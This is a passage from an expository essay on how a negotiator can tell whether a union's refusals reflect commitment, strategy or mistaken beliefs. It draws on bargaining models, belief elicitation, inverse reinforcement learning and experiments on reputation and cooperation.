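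The company is worse off if the drivers learn only that it has settled with the mechanics, and not who gave in. The settlement makes the drivers think the company is less likely to be obstinate, because an obstinate company would have settled only if the mechanics gave in. The company may then have to concede to the drivers immediately, even if the mechanics did give in.

### Commitment as a choice made each year

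In Abreu and Gul's model, bargainers are obstinate or ordinary from the start, and delay gradually reveals which. Pei's (2025) *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* drops the hidden types. Two players divide a new sum every period. Each can stay flexible or pay a small cost to bind itself for that period to a demand of at least half. A union leader might do this by repeatedly promising to resign unless members get a certain rise. If both players bind themselves to incompatible demands, that period's sum is lost. If only one player binds itself, it gets what it demanded. If neither does, they divide the sum as they did the last time they reached a division, so every settlement sets a precedent.

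If nothing the players did could change the precedent, neither would ever bind itself to a demand for less than the whole sum. Binding itself to a demand no higher than the precedent would waste money, and a player asking for more would do better to gamble on getting everything. The players' combined payoff would then be at most 1. Pei assumes that each extra part of the sum is worth less than the one before, so an equal division would give them a higher combined payoff. If a share of *x* is worth √x, two equal shares are worth 1.41 in total.

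When settlements do set precedents, Pei finds equilibria in which patient players with a small cost of commitment both insist on exactly half in almost every period, though neither cares about fairness. A player who stayed flexible would save that cost but risk losing the whole sum that year and setting a ruinous precedent. Pei shows only that such equilibria exist, and the same game has others that waste much more of the sum.

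If two such players insisted on half for thirty years, they would seem to an observer to be acting on principle. Each year's demand would be a real commitment, since the player could not back out of it that year, but thirty years of these demands would not be evidence that either player was a committed type. The manager could test for the difference by agreeing with the union in advance, in writing, that this year's division will have no bearing on any later one. A union that insisted on half because of the precedent would then no longer have a reason to, while one that believed in equal shares would still insist.

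## Separating what the agent wants from what it believes

A union that overestimated its chances in a strike would also keep insisting on half, whatever the agreement said about later years. To tell whether the union is acting from conviction or from a mistaken belief, the manager has to separate what it wants from what it believes, but every refusal she sees depends on both.

Suppose the two sides are disputing a sum V. The union believes a strike would win it the whole sum with probability p and nothing otherwise. The strike would cost it c either way. Striking is then worth pV − c to the union on average, so it refuses any settlement below that amount.

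Let V be 1. An optimistic union with p = 0.7 and c = 0.2 refuses anything below 0.5. So does a resolute union with p = 0.5 and c = 0, whose members don't mind striking at all. If the true chance of winning is 0.5, the optimistic union is mistaken, and seeing honest accounts might lower its minimum to 0.3. The same accounts would not change the resolute union's minimum, because its estimate is already correct.

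Suppose the sum in dispute is 2 next year. The optimistic union's minimum rises to 0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2, and the resolute union's to 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. Adding 1 to the sum adds p to the minimum, so the manager can infer the union's belief from the increase and then calculate the union's cost. She learns more from increasing the sum than she would from raising the cost of refusal, because p multiplies the sum and c does not.

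She is relying on an *exclusion restriction*, the assumption that some observed factor changes one hidden quantity and leaves another unchanged. Here the factor is the size of the prize, which changes what the union expects to win but is supposed to leave its odds and its costs alone. If that is wrong, she can mistake either union for the other:

| Union | Minimum when V = 1 | Minimum when V = 2 |
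|---|---|---|
| Optimistic (p = 0.7, c = 0.2) | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Resolute (p = 0.5, c = 0) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Optimistic, but a strike over the larger sum would last twice as long, so c rises to 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Resolute, but with more to win it talks itself into p = 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

Trying more values of V may not expose the mistake. If the cost of a strike is proportional to V, the optimistic union's minimum is always 0.5V, just like the resolute union's. The manager would have to learn about the cost another way, perhaps from how long past strikes lasted.

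### Beliefs from bets

Even if p and c never change, changes in V cannot separate pride in winning from confidence of winning, because the two affect a union's minimum only through their product. Suppose the members of a proud union with p = 0.5 and c = 0.2 value a pound won by striking at 1.4 times a pound gained in a settlement. The union's minimum is then 0.5 × 1.4V − 0.2, or 0.7V − 0.2, the same as the optimistic union's at every stake.

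Decision theorists ran into the same product of belief and value when they tried to measure beliefs. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) traces the attempt to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, who wanted to recover a person's probabilities from the bets she would accept. If she will pay at most £7 for a ticket that pays £10 if it rains, she presumably thinks the chance of rain is 0.7. But this inference assumes that a pound is worth as much to her in the rain as in the sun. Economists call this assumption *state-independent utility*, where a *state* is one way the world might turn out.

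The assumption that money is worth the same to someone whatever happens is often false. Tsakas's example is a woman whose husband has been paralysed by a serious illness and may or may not recover. The most she would pay for insurance that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed is $10,000. If money is worth the same to her in both cases, she must think he has a 90 per cent chance of recovering. But she may value money more if he is well enough to enjoy it with her. If a dollar would be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovered, the same decision fits a belief that he has only a 10 per cent chance. Her choices about insurance cannot rule out a factor of 81, though it may seem far-fetched.

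The trick works for any beliefs. Suppose an undecided union thinks the company is equally likely to give in or hold firm, and values a pound at 1 in either state. A confident union gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. To make it choose exactly as the undecided union does, divide the undecided union's probability in each state by the confident union's, and use the result as the confident union's value for a pound:

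| | The company gives in | The company holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided union's probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Undecided union's value for a pound | 1 | 1 |
| Confident union's probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Confident union's value for a pound | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 |
| Probability × value, for either union | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose an undecided union thinks the company is 50% likely to give in, and a confident union thinks it is 80% likely. The undecided union values a pound at 1 whether it wins or loses the dispute. The confident union values a pound at 0.625 after a victory and 2.5 after a defeat, perhaps because its members would be behind with their rent if they lost. A bet that wins £100 if the company gives in and loses £20 if it holds firm is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 20 = 40 to the undecided union and 0.8 × 62.5 − 0.2 × 50 = 40 to the confident one. The two unions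 would also place the same value on every other bet about whether the company gives in.

Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, reports that some theorists have concluded the problem does not matter, because the usual assumption predicts bets correctly even if the probabilities it produces are not the person's real beliefs. Tsakas replies that people often want to know someone's beliefs for other purposes. An investor who asks a property expert about future house prices wants to use the forecast, and does not care whether the expert will buy a house.

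The manager has such a purpose, because she wants to know what would happen if she opened the books. Suppose both unions learn that the real chance of the company giving in is only 0.2, while the value each puts on a pound stays the same. The undecided union now values the bet at 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 20 = 4 and still accepts it. The confident union values it at 0.2 × 62.5 − 0.8 × 50 = −27.5 and turns it down. So two unions that behaved identically before the accounts came out would behave differently afterwards. Tsakas describes a method by Jay Lu that involves giving people information and watching how their choices change, though it may need a lot of data.

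Savage told Robert Aumann in a letter that the difficulty was serious but that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

### Betting on a proxy

Tsakas proposes asking about a *proxy*, something related to the outcome but of no importance to the person once the outcome is known. Suppose the husband enters a drug trial in which he has a 50 per cent chance of receiving the drug and otherwise receives a placebo. His wife knows this but doesn't know which he received. She cares very much whether he recovers, but if he does, she doesn't care whether he had the drug or the placebo. A dollar is therefore worth the same to her in both cases, and her bets on which he received reveal her beliefs in the ordinary way.

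Suppose her bets show that if he recovers, she would put the chance that he had the drug at 0.80, and if he stays paralysed, at 0.40. Let *r* be her probability that he recovers during the trial. Her overall probability that he had the drug must come to 0.50:

0.80 × r + 0.40 × (1 − r) = 0.50, so r = 0.25

Her full set of beliefs follows:

| | He recovers | He stays paralysed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
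| He had the drug | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| He had the placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The placebo does nothing, so the probability she gives to his recovery if he had the placebo is the one she held before anyone mentioned a trial. An observer can calculate it as 0.05 / 0.50, or 0.10, without asking her to bet on her husband's recovery.

Four conditions must hold. She must not care about the proxy once she knows the outcome, which would fail if the drug had unpleasant side effects. Some result, here the placebo, must leave her original belief unchanged. She must accept the announced probability of 50 per cent. She must also think that the drug makes some difference, since otherwise both her answers would be 0.50 and any value of *r* would fit. If the first condition holds, an observer can test the fourth from her choices. The other three are assumptions that her choices might contradict but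 could never prove.

The result can be sensitive to the observer's assumptions. Suppose she privately suspects that the doctors favour her husband and puts his chance of getting the drug at 0.60. The same two answers would then imply that r = 0.5 and that she puts his chance of recovering without the drug at 0.25. An observer who assumed she accepted the official figure would report 0.10.

Tsakas argues that suitable proxies are easy to find. In another of his examples, a doctor predicts recovery, and the wife knows there is a 50 per cent chance that the doctor is a charlatan whose predictions are worthless. The manager could adapt this for the union by using a forecaster who predicts that the company will give in and has an even chance of being a charlatan. Suppose the union thinks the chance that he is a real expert would be 0.60 if the company gave in and 0.20 if it held firm. After hearing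 the forecast, the union must then believe there is a 0.75 probability that the company will give in. Without the forecast, it would put the probability at 0.75 × 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.60.

This calculation assumes that the union revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Tsakas notes that the method can allow for people who don't, but only with further data on how they revise their beliefs. That matters here because a union that is mistaken about the company may also be poor at judging forecasts.

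### Choices made year after year

Observers rarely offer unions bets about forecasters. They usually have only a record of past choices, each of which may have been made partly for its effect on later years. Economists analyse such records with *dynamic discrete choice* models. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys these models and their counterparts in machine learning.

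The models give the agent three properties that an observer can't see. Its *reward function* is how much it values each act in each situation. Its beliefs are what it expects each act to lead to. Its *discount factor* is how much weight it puts on next year compared with this one. The agent picks the act with the highest total value, but private influences that vary from year to year also affect its choice, so an observer sees how often it chooses each act rather than a fixed rule.

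Suppose relations at the bus company may be calm, tense or hostile, and each year the union either accepts or refuses an offer. From a perfect record, the manager would learn three numbers, the rate of refusal in each situation. Rawat and Rust's formula gives 22 unknowns. One is the discount factor, three are the rewards for refusing compared with accepting, and 18 are the union's beliefs about how likely each situation is to come next, given the current situation and the union's choice. Six of these beliefs follow from the others because probabilities must add up to 1, so the manager has to work out 16 unknowns from three numbers.

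Knowing the beliefs and the discount factor would not be enough either. Take any numbers you like, one for each situation, and call them *h*. Then change the rewards as follows:

new reward = old reward + discount factor × expected *h* next year − *h* this year

The agent seems to receive a bonus for moving into a situation with a high *h*, but it loses the bonus when it leaves. The gain and loss cancel over time, so its behaviour doesn't change. Rawat and Rust trace the result to work by Andrew Ng and colleagues in 1999.

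To see what this can do to an observer's conclusions, suppose there are only two situations, calm and dispute. Accepting always leads to calm next year and refusing always leads to dispute. The discount factor is 0.9, and *h* is 0 for calm and 1 for dispute. The change turns a practical union into a quarrelsome one:

| Situation and act | Practical union's reward | Quarrelsome union's reward |
|---|---|---|
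| Calm, accepts | 1 | 1 |
| Calm, refuses | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 |
| Dispute, accepts | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Dispute, refuses | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.4 |

The practical union would always rather have the money, while the quarrelsome one enjoys starting a dispute and hates to end it. Yet if the private influences have the standard form and size, each union refuses in 38 per cent of years in either situation, so an observer could not tell them apart from their records, however long.

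An even simpler way to make rewards fit, which Rawat and Rust point out, is to set the reward for each act equal to the logarithm of how often the agent chooses it. On this account, the agent just likes doing what it usually does and has no reason to think about the future. An observer can therefore explain any record of refusals by saying that the agent values refusing for its own sake, even if it refused for calculated reasons. Because this explanation fits any such record perfectly, its fit is no evidence that the agent is committed.

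The discount factor matters too, because an agent that gives no weight to the future cannot be refusing for the sake of later concessions. Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021), in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, explain that without further restrictions a model fits the data equally well with any discount factor between 0 and 1. They say an exclusion restriction can help, which requires something that changes what the agent can expect later but not what it gets now. One of their examples is Judith Chevalier and Austan Goolsbee's study of students buying textbooks. The resale price of a book doesn't affect how useful it is this term, so students who respond to it must be looking ahead. Even so, Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord have shown that such a restriction may only narrow the discount factor to a few possible values.

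### The usual ways out

The most common way to reduce the number of unknowns is to assume *rational expectations*, which means that the agent's beliefs match the real probabilities. The researcher can then estimate those beliefs from what actually happened after each act. The assumption may be close to the truth for a large firm in a settled market, but an observer who wants to know whether an agent is committed or mistaken cannot use it, because it rules out mistaken beliefs from the start.

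Researchers also usually fix one payoff in each situation. In the two-union example, fixing the reward for accepting at 1 in both situations yields the practical union, and fixing it at 1 in calm and 0 in a dispute yields the quarrelsome one. Both fit perfectly, so the fit cannot show which is right. Sometimes there is a good reason for the chosen value. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues of people reading fiction in instalments. A reader who gives up the story gets nothing more from it, so zero is a sensible payoff for quitting. It is harder to choose a payoff for a union that signs an agreement its members dislike.

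A third approach is to observe the agent in two environments. Suppose a new law sends every refusal to arbitration, so that relations are calm the next year whatever the union does. The practical union still refuses in 38 per cent of years. The quarrelsome union now gets a reward of 1.4 for refusing and never loses reward by ending a dispute, so it refuses in 60 per cent. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments in which acts have sufficiently different consequences are enough to determine the rewards, apart from a constant added to all of them. However, the proof assumes the beliefs are known. If neither union has understood the new law, and both still expect a refusal to start a dispute, both will still refuse in 38 per cent of calm years.

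An observer can make some predictions without separating what the agent wants from what it believes. If the company added a bonus worth 0.3 to every acceptance under the old rules, both unions would refuse in 31 per cent of years. Aguirregabiria and colleagues report that such predictions are generally possible for a single decision-maker when the payoff changes by a known amount. They are not generally possible when the change affects where each act leads, as with the arbitration law. They can also fail when several parties respond to one another, because the bonus would change what the company should expect from the union and so might change what the company does.

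### Known payoffs and unknown beliefs

An observer who is confident about what someone wants can reverse the method and infer what that person believes. Rawat and Rust mention a 2025 study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues, who assume that a server gets a payoff of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. The direction of each serve is then evidence of how the server thinks it affects her chance of winning the game from that score. By also placing some restrictions on the form her beliefs can take, Anderson and colleagues can estimate them without assuming they are correct.

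The method suits tennis because nearly everyone agrees about what the players are trying to do. Even there, a server might give up a point now to surprise her opponent later in the match, and an observer who considered only the current game would wrongly conclude that she held a false belief. The manager could use the method if she knew, for example, that the union's lawyer had a fee that depended only on winning the case. She can't use it on the union itself, because she is still trying to discover what the union wants.

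### Beliefs about a rival

In a dispute, many of the beliefs that matter are about what the other side will do. Economists usually assume that firms predict one another correctly, as they would in equilibrium. Aguirregabiria (2020), in *Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition*, argues that this assumption is least likely to hold in new markets and after changes in regulation. He cites studies that found biased beliefs after the deregulation of electricity in Britain and Texas and of telecommunications in the United States. The manager should likewise take the possibility of a mistake more seriously if the company has just changed hands.

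Relaxing the assumption means inferring beliefs and payoffs together. Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games*, do this using a factor that affects a rival's profits but affects the firm's own profits only through what the rival does. They study chains deciding where to open shops. A chain can open a shop more cheaply in an area where it already has some, so its network last year helps predict where it will open this year. They assume that last year's network has no direct effect on the other chain's profits. So if the other chain responds to that network, it must be because it is predicting what its rival will do.

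As a simplified example, suppose a firm values opening a shop at A − D × B, where A is the profit it would make if its rival stayed out, D is what it would lose if the rival opened too, and B is the probability it gives to the rival opening. The researcher doesn't know A, D or B, but she knows that the rival's actual probability of opening is 0.2 if it had no shops nearby last year, 0.5 if it had a few and 0.8 if it had many. From how often the firm opens shops, she works out that its value for opening is 0.1 lower when the rival had a few shops than when it had none, and a further 0.4 lower when the rival had many.

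If the firm's beliefs were accurate, B would rise by 0.3 each time and the two falls would be equal, whatever A and D were. The falls aren't equal, so some of the firm's beliefs are wrong. To find out which, the researcher needs to know B at two points. Suppose she has good reason to think the firm is right about areas where the rival has no shops and areas where it has many. Between these two kinds of area, B rises by 0.6 and the value falls by 0.5, so D is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. In areas with a few shops, B must then be 0.2 + 0.1 / 0.83, or about 0.32. The firm thinks its rival will open in about a third of these areas, but the rival actually opens in half.

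Aguirregabiria and Magesan prove general versions of both steps. The exclusion restriction alone is enough to test whether beliefs are accurate. If beliefs are reliable at two points, the restriction is also enough to recover the other beliefs and useful information about payoffs. In their application, they assume that a chain judges its rival correctly in places close to the rival's existing shops, but do not restrict its beliefs in places further away.

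Aguirregabiria and colleagues studied McDonald's and Burger King in the United Kingdom and report significant evidence that Burger King's beliefs were biased. Assuming that they were accurate made the estimated effect of competition on profits much too small. Suppose a rival's presence reduces a firm's profit by 1. The rival's chance of opening rises from 0.2 to 0.8 between two areas, but the firm thinks it rises only from 0.4 to 0.5, so the firm's value for opening falls by 0.1. A researcher who assumed accurate beliefs would divide 0.1 by 0.6 and conclude that the rival reduces profit by only 0.17, mistaking the firm's wrong belief for indifference to competition. A manager who assumes that the union understands the company's strength will make the same error, and see resolve in a union that has underestimated that strength.

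The method still depends on its assumptions. If customers had grown used to a chain's older shops, last year's network could directly reduce the other chain's profits. A researcher might then find biased beliefs where there were none. The assumption about nearby areas is also a judgement about beliefs, though a much weaker one than assuming that firms are right everywhere.

Other researchers restrict the kind of mistake a firm can make. In *level-k* models, the simplest firms hold some arbitrary belief about their rivals, firms at the next level assume that all their rivals are of the simplest kind, and so on. Aguirregabiria and colleagues note that these models allow only a few kinds of belief and do not include accurate beliefs as a special case. Researchers who use them therefore assume from the start that firms are mistaken, the opposite of the rational expectations assumption.

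### Asking the agent what it believes

Charles Manski's point about decision rules and beliefs applies to proposers in the ultimatum game as well as to responders. A proposer who offers half of €10 may be fair, or may fear that the responder will reject a smaller offer. In the brain-imaging study described earlier, responders rejected 56.7 per cent of offers of €3. A proposer who knew this would expect to keep €3.03 on average by offering €3, but €5 by offering half if the responder was sure to accept it. Offers below €3 would earn the proposer even less. An equal split is therefore poor evidence of generosity, since a greedy proposer with accurate beliefs might also prefer it to any of these low offers.

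Knowing what the proposer believes would help explain why he offers half. If he thinks responders accept €3 four times in five, he expects to keep €5.60 on average by offering it, so he gives up money by offering half and must want something besides money. If he thinks they accept it two times in five, he expects only €2.80, and his equal offer may be purely selfish.

People may not answer carefully unless they have a reason to, so experimenters often pay for accuracy. One common scheme pays 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it does not, where *q* is the probability the person reports. Someone who believes the chance is 0.6 expects to earn 0.76 by reporting 0.6 and only 0.67 by reporting 0.9. Her expected payment falls by the square of the difference between her report and her belief, so she maximizes it by reporting what she believes.

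That holds only if money is worth the same to her whatever happens, since the payment is a bet on the event. The confident union, which puts its chance of winning at 0.8 but values a pound four times as highly after a defeat, would do best by reporting 0.5. Tsakas says nearly all the methods economists use to elicit beliefs depend on this assumption. Paying people to answer questions about a proxy can solve the problem, provided they have no other stake in their answers.

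In a dispute, forecasters usually do gain from how others act on their reports. Suppose the union believes the company will give in with probability 0.6, and the manager offers to pay for its forecast under this scheme. She also concedes more to a confident union, so the union gains 0.4 × *q* from reporting *q*. Its best report is now 0.8, because a small exaggeration barely lowers its expected payment, while its gain in the negotiation rises in proportion to the exaggeration. Making the payment ten times as large would bring the report down to 0.62. But to choose the right payment or correct the report, the manager would need to know what the union gains by exaggerating, which would already tell her a good deal about its motives.

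A proxy makes it harder for the union to exaggerate, because the union has to work out which answers about the forecaster would make it look confident. A competent adviser could tell the union which answers to give, though. Aguirregabiria mentions an experimental design, developed with Xie, that asks no questions and identifies players' beliefs from their choices, even when the players care about each other's payoffs.

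The manager may learn more from forecasts the union made for its own use. If its treasurer has set aside four weeks of strike pay, the officers probably expect to win within about a month, because too small a budget would leave their members without money. She should trust the budget less if the officers knew she would see it.

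## Changing the situation so that the explanations come apart

A strike budget helps the manager only if the treasurer happens to have drawn one up. The manager can also create the evidence she needs by making her offer in a situation where the explanations predict different responses.

Suppose a committed union would refuse her offer with probability 0.95, whether it answered in public or in private. A strategic union would refuse with probability 0.9 in public, where the rail company is watching, and 0.2 in private. If she starts by thinking the two equally likely, her probability that the union is committed becomes

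after a public refusal: 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.9) ≈ 0.51

after a private refusal: 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.2) ≈ 0.83

She would need 29 independent public refusals to learn as much as she learns from one private refusal.

Now add a mistaken union, which refuses with probability 0.95 in either place until somebody shows it the true accounts, and with probability 0.1 afterwards. The accounts do not affect the other two unions. If the starting probabilities are 0.4 for committed, 0.4 for strategic and 0.2 for mistaken, a single refusal leads to these results:

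| Where the union refuses | Committed | Strategic | Mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| In public | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| In private | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| In public, after seeing the accounts | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| In private, after seeing the accounts | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

Privacy makes it much less likely that the union is strategic, but the odds that it is committed rather than mistaken stay at 2 to 1. Showing the accounts in public makes it unlikely that the union is mistaken but barely helps to distinguish commitment from strategy, so the manager needs both changes.

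She might make the changes one at a time, asking in private on Monday and again on Thursday after the union has read the accounts. If the two answers were independent, she would put the probability that the union is committed at 0.91 after two refusals. But a strategic union that refused in private on Monday probably had a reason, such as fear of a leak, and that reason will still apply on Thursday. She then learns nothing new from the second refusal about whether the union is being strategic, so 0.79 is the safer figure.

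### Taking away the audience

Economists can remove a strategic reason for generosity by using the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other must take what he gets. In *No good deed goes unpunished*, a review of why people distrust generosity, Raihani and Power (2021) note that people typically offer more in the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse the offer. The difference suggests how much of the generosity in the ultimatum game was meant to avoid a refusal.

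A private meeting is the manager's equivalent, but it removes only the rail company from the audience, and she is still part of it. If the union is bluffing to get 8 per cent out of her, it has as much reason to bluff in her office as on television, so the figure of 0.2 is far too low.

The union must also believe that the meeting is private. Suppose a strategic union thinks the rail company may well hear about it, and so refuses with probability 0.55 instead of 0.2. A private refusal should then raise the manager's estimate of the probability that the union is committed from 0.5 to only 0.63. If she wrongly assumes that the union trusts her discretion, she will still calculate 0.83.

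Even complete privacy may not remove the effect of reputation, because people may protect their reputations out of habit. Jordan and Rand (2019), in *Signaling when no one is watching*, studied how people react to someone else's selfishness. Punishing a selfish person can make the punisher look trustworthy, but sharing money is a stronger sign of trustworthiness, so people who have had a chance to share gain less from punishing. In an anonymous, one-time encounter, the chance to share should make no difference, since nobody has a reputation to gain. Yet across seven anonymous experiments with 8,440 participants, people reported more outrage when they had no chance to share. In four more experiments, with 6,076 participants, people without that chance also paid to punish more often.

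Jordan and Rand explain this by suggesting that people assume, as a rule of thumb, that their reputation is usually at stake. In support, they found that less deliberative people were more sensitive to the chance to share when they punished anonymously, but not when their reputations were at stake. *Why humans might help strangers* points out that people can never be certain they are unobserved, so it may also be sensible to act as though somebody is watching if being caught behaving badly would harm them more than behaving well for nothing.

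A union with such a habit would refuse in private even though it had only ever gained from refusing in public. The manager would conclude that the union was committed, and at that meeting it would act as a committed union does. But it might still give way later if it noticed that nobody was watching.

### Making the encounter the last

The manager can try to remove herself as an audience by making this the last time the union has anything to gain from her, like the last town in the chain-store game. In experiments on repeated games, cooperation tends to fall sharply near the end, but this does not show that everyone who stopped was cooperating for gain. Some people may be happy to cooperate with anyone who cooperates with them, and stop because they expect the other player to stop.

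Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, found a way to distinguish these two reasons. Pairs of students played a game in which each could cooperate or defect. Both got 22 points if both cooperated and 15 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 33 and the other got 10. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.6. The players did not know whether a round would be the last, so each wrote down one decision in case it was and another in case it was not. The player who moved second also wrote down separate decisions for if the first player cooperated and if the first player defected.

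In the last round, a second player who chose to cooperate if the first player had cooperated would get 22 points instead of the 33 he could get by defecting. There were no later rounds in which his cooperation could be rewarded, and he did not have to guess what his partner had done, so his reason cannot have been purely strategic.

Among the 30 second players who answered in this way, the choices were as follows:

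| What the second player chose | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Always defect | 44% |
| Return cooperation only if the game will continue | 33% |
| Return cooperation even in the last round | 6% |
| Always cooperate | Under 5% |
| Other combinations | 13% |

People who returned cooperation only when the game was going to continue accounted for 57 per cent of all the second players' cooperative acts. An observer who saw a second player cooperate in the middle of a game and took it as a sign of principle would have been wrong more often than not.

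Reuben and Suetens also ran two comparison groups of 30 pairs. In one, players knew before choosing whether the round was the last, and in the other they also played the game in the normal way, with the second player seeing the first player's move. Cooperation rates did not differ significantly between the groups, so asking for hypothetical answers does not seem to have changed behaviour much. However, groups of this size could be too small to detect a modest effect.

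The first players' decisions were harder to interpret because they had to guess what their partners would do. In 42 per cent of cases they chose to cooperate if the game would continue and defect if it would not. The manager can avoid this difficulty by signing her offer before the union replies. The union can then answer without having to guess whether she will keep her side of the bargain.

A union that gives way in the last encounter may have been pursuing future gains that did not exist. In the Reuben and Suetens experiment, returning cooperation only while the game continued earned an average of 48.0 points, against 48.1 for always defecting. The later *Instrumental Reciprocity as an Error* (Reuben and Suetens, 2018) used games in which this strategy was a mistake for anyone who wanted to maximise their own payoff, whatever they believed about the other player, yet it was still one of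 the most common ways of cooperating. So yielding in the last encounter is evidence that the agent was acting for the sake of the future, but it doesn't show that the agent was right about what the future would bring. A union may be both strategic and mistaken if it fights today because it overestimates how much the rail company cares.

Real disputes seldom have a true last encounter. If the drivers' union will merge with a larger one next year, its officers may hope for jobs there and want a reputation for toughness. The union may also doubt that an offer is final because an earlier "final offer" was followed by a better one the next week.

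### Correcting the facts

The accounts are a useful test only if they address the union's actual mistake. An audited profit figure will not help a union that knows the company's profits but overestimates how long its own members will stay out. The union must also believe the figures, and it has some reason to doubt them because the manager would like it to think the company is poor. Figures from an independent auditor whom the union helps to choose would be more convincing.

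If the union yields after reading the accounts, the manager still can't be sure it had held out because of a mistaken belief. A strategic union that has decided to give up needs an excuse, and the accounts give it a good one. Its officers can tell the members and the rail company that they were firm until the facts changed. As the first section explained, a union that cares about fairness may also yield because the accounts make the offer look fairer.

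The size and direction of the change can help here. Suppose the union says it wants 8 per cent because it believes the company made £10 million last year. If the accounts show £9 million, a union that had just got the figure wrong should lower its demand a little. A sudden retreat to 4 per cent suggests that it was looking for a way out. If the accounts show £12 million, the mistaken union should ask for more, while a union looking for an excuse to settle would not find one in the higher figure. A manager who only offers corrections in her own favour will not see how the union responds to higher profits.

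### Offering money or recognition

The manager could also improve her offer by adding money, such as a one-off payment of £500 to each current driver. Or she could offer something with little cash value that concedes the principle, such as a public statement that new drivers do equal work and that the company was wrong to call them trainees.

A strategic union that wants a larger settlement should take the payment if it is large enough. A union that values equal pay may care more about the statement, and may find the payment insulting because accepting it would mean selling out current drivers' future colleagues. A union that mistakenly expects to win the whole dispute next week has little use for the statement, and will take the payment only if it exceeds what the union thinks it can win.

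Psychologists use the term *sacred value* for something that people treat as impossible to exchange for money or other ordinary goods. In surveys published in 2007, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues presented Israeli settlers and Palestinian refugees with hypothetical peace deals that required their own side to give up something important, such as land or the refugees' right to return. Some versions added a material benefit, while others added a symbolic sacrifice by the other side. Among people who regarded the issue as sacred, material benefits increased outrage and support for violence, while symbolic sacrifices reduced both.

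A payment that makes the other side angrier is hard to explain if that side only wants a higher price. But these were opinions about imaginary deals, and a negotiator has good reason to fake outrage. If calling something sacred persuades the manager to stop haggling, any union with something to gain will call it sacred. Jordan and Rand's experiments are another reason for caution, because even anonymous participants reported more outrage when condemning somebody would have done more for their reputations.

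A union that holds a principle sacred is supposed to refuse any payment to give it up, whereas one that is posturing will accept if the payment is high enough. The manager could therefore raise the payment in private, where accepting would be less embarrassing. If the union accepts £2,000 a head after calling £500 an insult, it was willing to trade the principle for money. If it refuses both, it may hold the principle sacred, or it may have learned from the first increase that refusing leads to a better offer. She should decide in advance how high she will go and tell the union that she will not go higher, although this brings back the difficulty of making a final offer believable. The higher offer may also offend a union that meant what it said.

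Symbolic offers are ambiguous too. A strategic union that wants to retreat without looking weak will accept a statement of principle. Acceptance is better evidence of a sincere value if the union gives up something valuable that it could have had instead, such as part of the pay rise.

### Acting without looking at the cost

Another approach is to observe how the union reaches its decision. People often distrust a friend who asks how heavy the boxes are before agreeing to help with a move. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) built a model in *Cooperate without looking* to explain why it can make sense to care whether someone asks first. In each round of their *envelope game*, a helper receives a sealed envelope showing how much she could gain by letting her partner down. She chooses whether to look inside, then helps or defects. The partner sees both choices and decides whether to continue.

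Suppose a helper and her partner each gain 1 when she helps. When she defects, she usually gains 2, but in one round out of four she gains 10. The partner loses 5 whenever she defects. If the partner is willing to continue, there is another round with probability 0.8. A helper who always helps then expects a total of 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5.

If the partner objects only to defection, the helper can do better by looking every time and defecting only when the envelope contains 10. She then earns 8.1 on average and the partner loses 1.25, so he would rather not deal with her. But if he leaves whenever she looks, she may as well take whatever is in the envelope once she has looked, because the relationship is over. She would get 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4 on average, less than the 5 she can expect if she never looks. Helping without looking is therefore an equilibrium.

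The general conditions are short. Let *a* be the helper's gain from one round of helping, *w* the chance of another round, *p* the chance of a low temptation, and *l* and *h* the low and high temptations. Helping without looking can be stable if

a / (1 − w) ≥ p × l + (1 − p) × h

while helping after looking can be stable only if

a / (1 − w) ≥ h

A helper who does not look can be reliable when the average temptation is small enough to resist but the largest is not. In the example, 5 is more than the average temptation of 4 but less than the maximum of 10. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) applies a similar idea to people who do not play repeatedly but become more attractive as partners by refusing to look.

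This helper doesn't especially care about helping. She would take the 10 if she saw it, and she avoids looking because her partner would leave if she looked. Her behaviour resembles tying her hands more than revealing what she is like. But Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations in which successful behaviour spread, and some settled on helping without looking. A person could learn or inherit this habit without working out its advantages, and might just feel that looking is wrong. She would then be sincerely committed, even though the habit spread because it benefited the people who had it.

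Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, recorded whether participants checked the cost of helping before deciding and, in another test, how long they took to decide once they knew the cost. Participants checked less and decided faster when others could see how they decided, and those who helped without calculating proved more trustworthy.

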